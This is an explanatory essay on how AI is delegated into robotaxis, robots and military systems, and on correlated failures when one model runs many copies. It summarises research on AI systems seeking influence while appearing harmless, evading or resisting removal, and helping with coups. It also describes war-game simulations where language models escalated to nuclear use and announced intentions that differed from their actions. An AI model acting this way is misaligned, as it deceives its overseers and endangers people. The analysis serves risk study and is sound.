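Most of the delegation described so far takes place in offices, where an AI acts by sending messages, spending money or changing records. An AI that operates a car or a robot can also move heavy objects near people. Karnofsky expects companies to put AI systems in both because doing so is profitable. With vehicles, the main saving is drivers' wages, since a company that has developed driving software can install it in every vehicle.

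### What a driver costs

Running a truck in the United States cost an average of $2.336 a mile in 2025, including $1.028 for the driver's pay and benefits, according to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026). Most of the other costs in the table come from *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), an annual study by ATRI, a trucking research institute.

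| Cost | Dollars per mile | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay and benefits | 1.028 | 44% |
| Fuel | 0.482 | 21% |
| Truck and trailer | 0.404 | 17% |
| Repair and maintenance | 0.215 | 9% |
| Insurance premiums | 0.106 | 5% |
| Tires | 0.050 | 2% |
| Tolls and everything else | 0.051 | 2% |

The average truck covered 85,991 miles in the year, so its driver cost about $88,400. The owner would save money with any driving system that cost less than that a year, including sensors, software fees and remote staff. Competition would make such a system hard to refuse, because truckload carriers had average operating margins below 1%, or roughly two cents a mile (ATRI, 2026). A rival that cut its costs by a tenth could charge 23 cents a mile less, and a carrier that kept its drivers could not match that price for long.

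Developing the software is largely a fixed cost, like training a frontier model. Pony AI, a Chinese driverless taxi company, had operating expenses of $76.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026). That was about $27,700 for each of its 2,768 taxis. With 20,000 taxis and the same budget, it would be about $3,800 per taxi. A fleet that size would surely need a bigger budget, but these expenses rose only 3.1% in a year while revenue rose 75.2%, according to 杨's *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (2026).

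The robotaxi business still loses money. Pony AI's cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen each take in more than they cost to run, but not enough to pay for research and expansion. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) shows an operating loss of $68.7 million on revenue of $44.6 million for the quarter ending September 30, 2026. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, is part of a division of Alphabet, Google's parent, that also includes other ventures. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the same quarter. Expansion is also slow. BCG's *Here at last the evolution of the robotaxi* estimates that entering a city takes up to two years and roughly $15 million to $30 million. For robotaxis, then, premise 2 still depends on the profits investors expect rather than on profits companies have made.

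### Fleets in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It operates in 15 American cities, and in California alone it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But its cars drove 47.9% of their California miles that quarter without a passenger, so the fleet may have grown faster than demand.

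The Chinese companies are expanding at a similar pace. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Pony AI aims to have 3,500 taxis by the end of the year, and its competitor WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in July. Sacra's *Robotaxi Profitability Hinges on Utilization* reports that Tesla was running robotaxis in Austin, Dallas and Houston by April 2026, but gives no fleet size.

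Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide together had roughly 8,600 vehicles, whereas Americans own more than 280 million. If every robotaxi stopped for good tomorrow, most passengers would find another way to travel. Society doesn't depend on driverless cars yet, although a city could come to depend on them if it let its bus routes and taxi firms disappear.

Warehouse robots are far more numerous. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, but most of them carry shelves or sort parcels inside buildings designed for them. Humanoid robots, which could in principle do many of the jobs people do, are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, most of them Chinese.

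### Which models control the machines

Karnofsky's scenario is most worrying if the AI that works in offices also operates the cars and robots, but in late 2026 it mostly doesn't. Robotaxis run on specialised driving software, which uses data from cameras and other sensors to decide how to steer and brake many times a second. The software runs on a computer in the car because a reply from a distant data centre would take too long. Pony AI trains its software in a simulator called PonyWorld, where it practises rare traffic situations and learns from the results. The company says the same training works for its taxis and its trucks.

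Driving software has its own weights, so a flaw in a frontier model's weights would not directly affect a robotaxi. A flaw in Pony AI's software could affect thousands of Pony AI's vehicles, but not Waymo's. However, Waymo has used Google's Gemini models to help train the part of its system that interprets unusual scenes, so its driving model could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes.

Some robots are starting to run on models adapted from frontier models. To make a vision-language-action model, engineers take a general model trained on images and text and train it further to produce movements. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics this way in 2025. In a later version, one model breaks a task such as sorting laundry into steps, and another turns each step into motor commands. Google DeepMind showed the same model operating a two-armed laboratory robot and a humanoid made by another company,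 Apptronik. If manufacturers widely adopt a few such models, one set of weights could operate many brands of machine, and those machines could share faults with the underlying general model. This would be close to Karnofsky's scenario, but it is still only a possibility because thousands of humanoids are in use, not millions.

A frontier model can also direct machines it cannot operate. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent sends a warehouse system an order to move a pallet to a loading bay. The robot's own software chooses the route and stops the robot if somebody steps in front of it. The agent needs only a connection to the warehouse system and permission to give orders, so one frontier model could direct machines from dozens of manufacturers. The robots' software would prevent most collisions, but it would not block an order that sent a hospital's supplies to the wrong city.

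If companies connect one AI to the systems that drive many machines, it could direct those machines without driving any of them itself. How much harm it could cause would depend on which orders those systems accept.

### Updates and commands

A robotaxi company keeps a permanent connection to its cars, which lets it replace their software overnight and order them to pull over, avoid a neighbourhood or return to a depot. It can also answer questions when a car's software is unsure what to do. At Waymo, remote staff advise the car on the safest action, and it normally proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The staff don't drive the car themselves. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles. Hubbard notes that the rate per mile did not improve on the previous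 quarter, so a larger fleet will need more remote staff unless the software gets better.

The connection between a company and its cars is a safety feature. A company can correct a fault in every car it runs, whereas other drivers learn nothing from one person's mistake. It can also restrict the whole fleet while it looks for a solution. For example, Waymo stopped using freeways in the spring of 2026 and did not resume until the end of July, more than two months later.

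The same connection could spread a fault or an attack. Companies can limit the danger by installing an update on a few cars first, which should reveal faults that appear in everyday driving but may miss those that appear only in a flood or a blackout. An attacker who gained control of the update system could remotely change the software in thousands of cars. So could an AI coding agent, if the company let it release software without a person's approval. A frontier model used to write software at the company might therefore affect its fleet of cars.

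Cars with many different owners can still all depend on one company's software. In Pony AI's overseas business, partners such as Uber buy the cars and put them into service, then pay Pony AI a technology fee for as long as the cars run. Partners have committed to more than 4,000 cars on these terms, all of which will depend on Pony AI's software.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes a car would first send staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but that so many sent requests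 at once that a backlog built up. Cars waited in the road for answers, adding to the traffic jams.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a city hearing on the failure in March 2026. If all 70 were on duty and each answer took a minute, they could easily handle 50 requests a minute. But if 350 cars asked at the same moment, the last would wait five minutes for an answer, and new requests would keep arriving in the meantime.

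Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blackout area that day. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but appears to be counting stops rather than cars. It also reports that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes.

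Waymo announced that it was suspending the service a little after 7 p.m., according to Mission Local (2025). It let passengers finish their trips, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves, but in at least 63 cases somebody had to go out and retrieve a car. The fleet was back in service by Sunday afternoon.

This could happen without any car being defective. Asking for help was a sensible rule for one car at a broken traffic light, but it failed when hundreds of cars asked the same small staff at once. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the checks during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale.

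Waymo responded with a software update that gave every car information about power cuts so that it could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted the company to hire more remote staff, which Waymo had also said it would do. The update is probably the better remedy for traffic jams, but it also means that people will check fewer of the cars' decisions as the fleet grows.

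Baidu had a similar failure in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, when at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the road, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The failure began at 8:57 p.m. and left some passengers on an expressway, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* adds that people were stuck for hours and that videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped cars. Nobody was hurt. Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan, so most may have kept running.

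The police cited only a system failure. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) blames the failures in Wuhan and San Francisco on dependence on central cloud systems. That is plausible for Wuhan, but in San Francisco the bottleneck was human staff. Afterwards China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. Approvals had resumed in at least Shanghai by November, when Pony AI was adding newly approved driverless cars there.

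### What the crash record can and can't tell us

Robotaxis appear to crash less than people do. The most careful comparison is a 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The study compares their crash rate with one for human drivers, calculated from police records in the same areas and adjusted to match the streets where Waymo's cars drove most. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. That percentage is based on only a handful of serious crashes, and Waymo's own staff did the analysis.

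Later figures also show a reduction. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo put the reduction in that city at 88%. Social Capital, an investment firm, gives 92% over 170 million miles, without explaining the comparison. Insurance prices are a more independent check, because insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. Pony AI reports that insuring one of its newest taxis now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the US average of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have only about two in 170 million miles.

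If these results hold up, replacing human drivers would save many lives, which is a strong argument for letting the fleets grow. But crash rates don't measure the harm done in San Francisco, because they don't count delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late because robotaxis are blocking the road.

A long record of safe driving is also weak evidence about the chance of a disaster that affects every car at once. Each of the 170 million miles driven is a separate test for ordinary crashes, but the number of tests for a faulty update is closer to the number of updates. If a company has released 300 updates without a disaster, the true risk could still be as high as 1% per update, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without one. Driving another 100 million miles on the same software would barely change that estimate.

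In both San Francisco and Wuhan the cars stopped, which is usually the safest response when a car's software can't handle a situation. People could walk up to them and move them. A fault that made a thousand cars accelerate or fail to brake would be far more dangerous, and almost impossible to predict from the fleet's past crash rate.

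## AI in military systems

Armed forces have a reason to let machines carry on alone when they lose contact with people. A robotaxi that loses contact with the people who help it can stop and wait, but an attack drone that did the same would be useless, because the enemy will cut the connection on purpose.

Karnofsky expects AI systems to operate military drones and aircraft, but profit is only part of the reason. States also want these systems to gain an advantage over their enemies, and a government that fears losing a war may accept risks that a company would not. Governments also have strong reasons to be careful, since an unreliable weapon can kill their own soldiers or start an unintended fight.

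A developer may earn little from military work compared with its other sales. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That averages at most $100 million a year, which Anthropic takes in about every 13 hours at its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026. Cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic more, several hundred million dollars, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Military work also gives a developer influence over how the state uses AI. A government that depends on a developer has reasons to protect it, for example by restricting chip exports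 to the developer's foreign competitors, which Anthropic has urged.

### How a drone comes to act alone

Suppose each of an army's drones has a pilot who steers it by radio using live video. The enemy jams the radio, and pilots lose the video just before the drones reach their targets. The army responds with software that keeps a drone on course for a target its pilot has already chosen. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs an average of nearly seven drones per hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than two with it. Ukraine and Russia also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable keeps the pilot in control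 but limits where the drone can go.

Some attacks are too fast for a person to respond to, even when the connection works. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. If an operator takes 15 seconds to decide whether it is hostile, only five are left to shoot it down. Navies have therefore let some short-range guns fire automatically for decades, although an incoming missile is much easier to recognise than a soldier among civilians.

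The army also runs short of pilots. If one operator supervises 50 drones and each finds a possible target every ten minutes, she has 300 decisions to make in an hour, or 12 seconds for each. To give her 30 seconds for each, the army would have to hire more operators, fly fewer drones or let the drones decide some cases themselves.

Finally, each side has to guess how far the other has automated. A drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and an enemy could remove the approval step with a software update just before an attack. A general who prefers to keep people in charge may automate anyway for fear that the other side already has, much as developers cut precautions in the race models.

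### What frontier models do for armed forces

Much military AI work resembles office work. Models summarise reports, search archives and plan deliveries, and a mistake might send fuel to the wrong base. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for such general use, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini.

Planning and targeting advice is more dangerous, because officers may use force based on it. In February 2026 Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude in national security agencies, and called them "mission-critical". The Washington Post reported in March that US forces fighting Iran had used Claude, inside a system called Maven, to suggest and rank targets. Even if a person approves every strike, an officer with hundreds of suggested targets is in the same position as a claims officer who approves payments in batches,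 and automation bias probably affects both.

Frontier models are a poor fit for weapons that select and attack targets themselves, because these weapons, like robotaxis, need fast software on board. Amodei's list contains no such weapons, and Anthropic's contracts had always excluded them. As with warehouse robots, a frontier model could still direct drones it doesn't fly by choosing, for example, the area they search or the kinds of vehicle they attack.

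### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic gave them a dedicated version, Claude Gov. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms allowed some uses that the commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

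Amodei gives different reasons for the two limits. He objects to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because frontier models are not yet reliable enough to run them and proper safeguards don't exist. He thinks such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Anthropic might therefore drop its limit on autonomous weapons as its models improve.

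In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

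Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to DW. If so, the limits would not have prevented anything the Pentagon wanted to do. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) suggests that the dispute may have been about how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon's last offer contained legal terms that would let the Pentagon disregard the limits at will.

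The phrase "all lawful uses" mattered because the law permits a great deal. No treaty bans weapons that choose their own targets, and a 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without requiring a person to approve each attack. Under that wording, the Pentagon could have changed its own policy on autonomous weapons and used Claude under the new policy.

### The designation and the courts

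At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

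Because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government justified its three actions solely with a four-page memo, which officials wrote after taking two of them. Officials had argued that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude after delivery, but they backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating immediately after the designation, telling Anthropic "we are very close here".

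On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat Anthropic as a risk after the company refused to allow the two uses. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the government.

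Anthropic and the Pentagon both based arguments on the unpredictability of AI. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic thinks an unpredictable model might attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon fears that it might refuse to attack legitimate targets. If both are right, it makes sense to keep such models out of weapons for now, but the ruling leaves that decision to the Pentagon.

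### Can a company refuse?

Anthropic refused, and its quarterly revenue still more than tripled between the start of 2026 and the third quarter. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, so it might have grown even faster without the dispute. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

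The refusal did much less to limit the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that resemble Anthropic's. But OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. It therefore relies on the law and policy that Anthropic considered inadequate.

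Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity, even though their employers had not refused the Pentagon's demands. Former military officers and several technology industry associations also filed in support. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

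Anthropic was in an unusually good position to resist. Most of its revenue came from other businesses, and its models were good enough that the government was still discussing work involving Claude Mythos in August. A start-up that depended on defence contractors might not have survived a ban on dealing with them. Even Anthropic would have had less choice if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, though nobody has tested in court whether that law can force a developer to remove limits from a model. The case suggests that a rich developer can keep its own models out of some military work, but can't stop that work while a competitor is willing to do it.

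### A drone command and a drafting process

Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. It would be the US military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, and would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of November 30 set out the schedule, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports:

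- By December 4, the project's leaders were to send instructions to the armed forces and direct them to create career fields for robotics.
- By December 31, they are to consult Congress about the command's powers, including powers over purchasing.
- By January 7, 2027, the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander.
- By October 1, 2027, the command is to begin operating.

A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress passes no law, so a delay in Congress might not stop the project.

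The command's mission, according to the memo, is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. An unmanned drone can still have a remote pilot, so this mission doesn't determine how much the drones may decide alone. But a force with far more drones than operators will face the same problem as the operator with 12 seconds for each target.

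International rules are developing more slowly. On November 21, 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to begin work on an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They gave themselves two years to finish, by which time the American command could have been operating for a year. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's president, Julien Thoni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". He expects the talks to establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation.

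The countries left open whether the instrument will be legally binding. A majority wanted a binding agreement, but decisions required consensus, so any one country could block it. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from the United States and Russia. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down". The consensus rule gives the countries best able to build the weapons a veto over limits on them, but an agreement without those countries would do little to limit what they build.

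### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders in a crisis. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) published the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, copies of one model led eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. Some simulations started peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

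All five models escalated at least some of the conflicts, in ways that were hard to predict, and several built up arms even after a peaceful start. Nuclear attacks were rare, and were most common with a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, so this result is weak evidence about finished products.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. More than 100 experts took part in teams, and the models simulated such teams. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but differed significantly on individual actions and on how much force to use. A model could therefore seem sound to officers who test it on routine cases and still give different advice from human experts about an attack.

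In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three much newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because real crises often have deadlines.

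These results may not predict what models would do in real use. A model may treat the exercise as fiction and escalate the conflict as a thriller would. The designers also choose the actions, the scoring and the wording of the instructions, any of which can push a model towards war. People playing war games may also take risks that real leaders would refuse, because the players face no real losses. The 21 games, played between three models that all now have successors, are too few to estimate reliably how often models behave this way.

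The simulations are more useful as a warning about taking advice from language models. An officer is unlikely to let a model launch a missile, but may well ask one to compare options during a crisis. If its recommendations shift with a deadline or a small change in the question, the officer needs to know that beforehand. An armed force could find out by running the same simulated crisis hundreds of times with different wording.

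### Regaining control of an armed system

Loss of control would be harder to reverse in military systems because they can use force. Engineers can move a stalled taxi, but they may be unable to approach an air-defence battery that is firing at everything nearby. The same weapons could also help a small group of people seize power. However, an army can use force to stop its own systems, and it can destroy its drones or their control stations more easily than a city can replace its taxis.

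Secrecy makes faults harder to find. Anthropic's commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If Claude behaved strangely on a classified network, the Pentagon might notice, but Anthropic's staff, who know the model best, would learn of it only if the Pentagon told them. Other countries using related models would probably learn even less.

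War also increases the pressure to give AI more power. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine conflicts other than wars between great powers and describe three ways in which they could make loss of control more likely:

- Commanders who are short of time may deploy a system before anyone has made it safe.
- A state that has lost many officials and officers may use AI to replace them, which gives the AI more information and authority.
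- When many AI systems and people interact in a war, it becomes harder to see that something has gone wrong, work out which system caused it and stop it.

They call this the most speculative part of their paper and don't estimate a probability. The danger also depends on whether the countries or groups fighting such wars can get very capable AI. The pressure could even reduce the danger, since armies value predictable weapons, and AI that supports officers without replacing them might improve oversight.

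Like the benefits office with its backlog, an armed force may keep a faulty system running because it can't do without it, and the threat of attack makes it more dangerous to shut the system down for repairs. Suppose an air-defence system has a fault that gives it a 1% chance each month of shooting down a friendly aircraft, and repairs would take it out of service for two weeks. In peacetime, commanders would probably order the repairs. If they expected an air raid during those two weeks, they would probably keep the system running.

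The Pentagon's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence for this reluctance. It declared Claude a risk to national security with immediate effect, yet required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months while the Pentagon switched to other suppliers. It did this even though those suppliers were ready and the president had publicly ordered it to stop using Claude. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Claude had not malfunctioned, however, and the Pentagon might have withdrawn it faster after a real failure.

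## When one model does many jobs

While the Pentagon was using one version of Claude to rank targets, businesses were using others to write software and do office work. One model can serve such different customers because training gives it general skills, and its copies need only new instructions and connections to do another job. Premise 3 is that one failure can do more damage when AI systems are numerous and have consequential roles. How much more depends on how many separate models do the work and whether they fail in the same circumstances.

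### Why a few developers do most of the work

Increasing returns to scale give larger developers an advantage over smaller ones. In Epoch AI's formula, with c equal to 1, a developer with half as much of each kind of compute as a rival produces a quarter as much output. It spends half as much on compute, so each unit of output costs it twice as much. The formula suggests that few companies can compete at the frontier, but it doesn't imply that one must win, because it stops holding at some scale.

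Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in late 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and everyone else 12%. The revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 suggest that the market is still concentrated.

The industry could become more concentrated. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought on how a few people might use AI to seize power, cites rising development costs and the possibility that governments will merge projects. It also says that a developer whose AI systems outperformed human experts at AI research could pull far ahead of its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, said in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three of their best models, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything.

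Thousands of other models exist, and customers can often switch between them within days. But many are adaptations of the same few base models, and most are much less capable than the leading ones. Kokotajlo's phrase is also accurate only if a million copies amount to one mind, which is a separate question from how many companies there are.

### A fault that every copy shares

A common-cause failure can begin with a flaw in the weights, a bad update, malicious text that fools every copy of the model that reads it, or a power cut at a data centre. The cars that stalled in San Francisco shared a rule about when to ask for help.

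Suppose a million copies of one model are at work and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, 100 fail daily. Now suppose a tenth of that risk comes from a fault all the copies share. Each copy still has the same chance of failing, but the failures are distributed differently. On a typical day about 90 copies fail, and on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years, all million fail together. If ten separate models did the work, with 100,000 copies each, joint failures would happen ten times as often, but each would affect only a tenth of the copies. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

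| | No shared risk | One model, a tenth of the risk shared | Ten models, a tenth of the risk shared within each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Failures on a typical day | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Time between joint failures | – | 274 years | 27 years |
| Copies that fail in each | – | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

The average is the same in every column, but the harm may differ. If one of ten models fails, the other nine can cover its work by each doing 11% more, perhaps on the chips that the failed copies were using. If the only model fails, people have to do the work, and the benefits office can't do it with the 11 of its 63 employees that it kept.

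As with the robotaxis' crash record, experience is a poor guide to this risk, because a company that ran the million copies for ten years would have a 96% chance of never seeing a joint failure.

The benefit of having ten models depends on how different they are. If their joint failures were independent, all ten would practically never fail on the same day. But if a fifth of each model's joint failures came from a cause common to all ten, such as the same mistake in their training text, every copy would fail together about once in 1,370 years, only five times less often than with a single model.

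Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected less than 1% of Windows computers, but the disruption was wide because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that other people depend on. A model's market share may similarly understate how much depends on it. A model that gave subtly bad advice would also keep running, so its fault would be harder to notice than CrowdStrike's.

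### Correlated automation failure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a more dangerous kind of joint failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects training to produce some systems that seek influence, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Such systems make themselves useful and look harmless while that brings them more influence. A few fail conspicuously; for example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People fix these small failures, and if they do it well, they may never get a medium-sized warning.

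Society meanwhile comes to depend on automation so heavily that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". The systems then have less to gain from good behaviour, because nobody could take their influence away after such a failure. Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong in response to the shock, which would put others in situations unlike anything in their training, and they would go wrong too. Human panic would make it worse.

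In this account, systems can go wrong together without sharing weights or exchanging messages, because the same events change what each of them stands to gain or because each one's failure disturbs the next. Ten different models would therefore give less protection than the table suggests.

Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He finds it very plausible that it would by default, but says it might not, because developers improve models gradually and a model may already be doing roughly what they want before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. Without influence-seeking, the cascade he describes would be a severe accident, but people would not afterwards face capable systems that resisted removal.

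### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, which they called algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent evaluators would. Suppose two firms hire from the same pool, and an algorithm ranks applicants slightly better than either firm's staff. Each firm gains by adopting it. But if both do, the firm that chooses second takes the next applicant on the same flawed list, when its own staff might have spotted someone the algorithm underrated.

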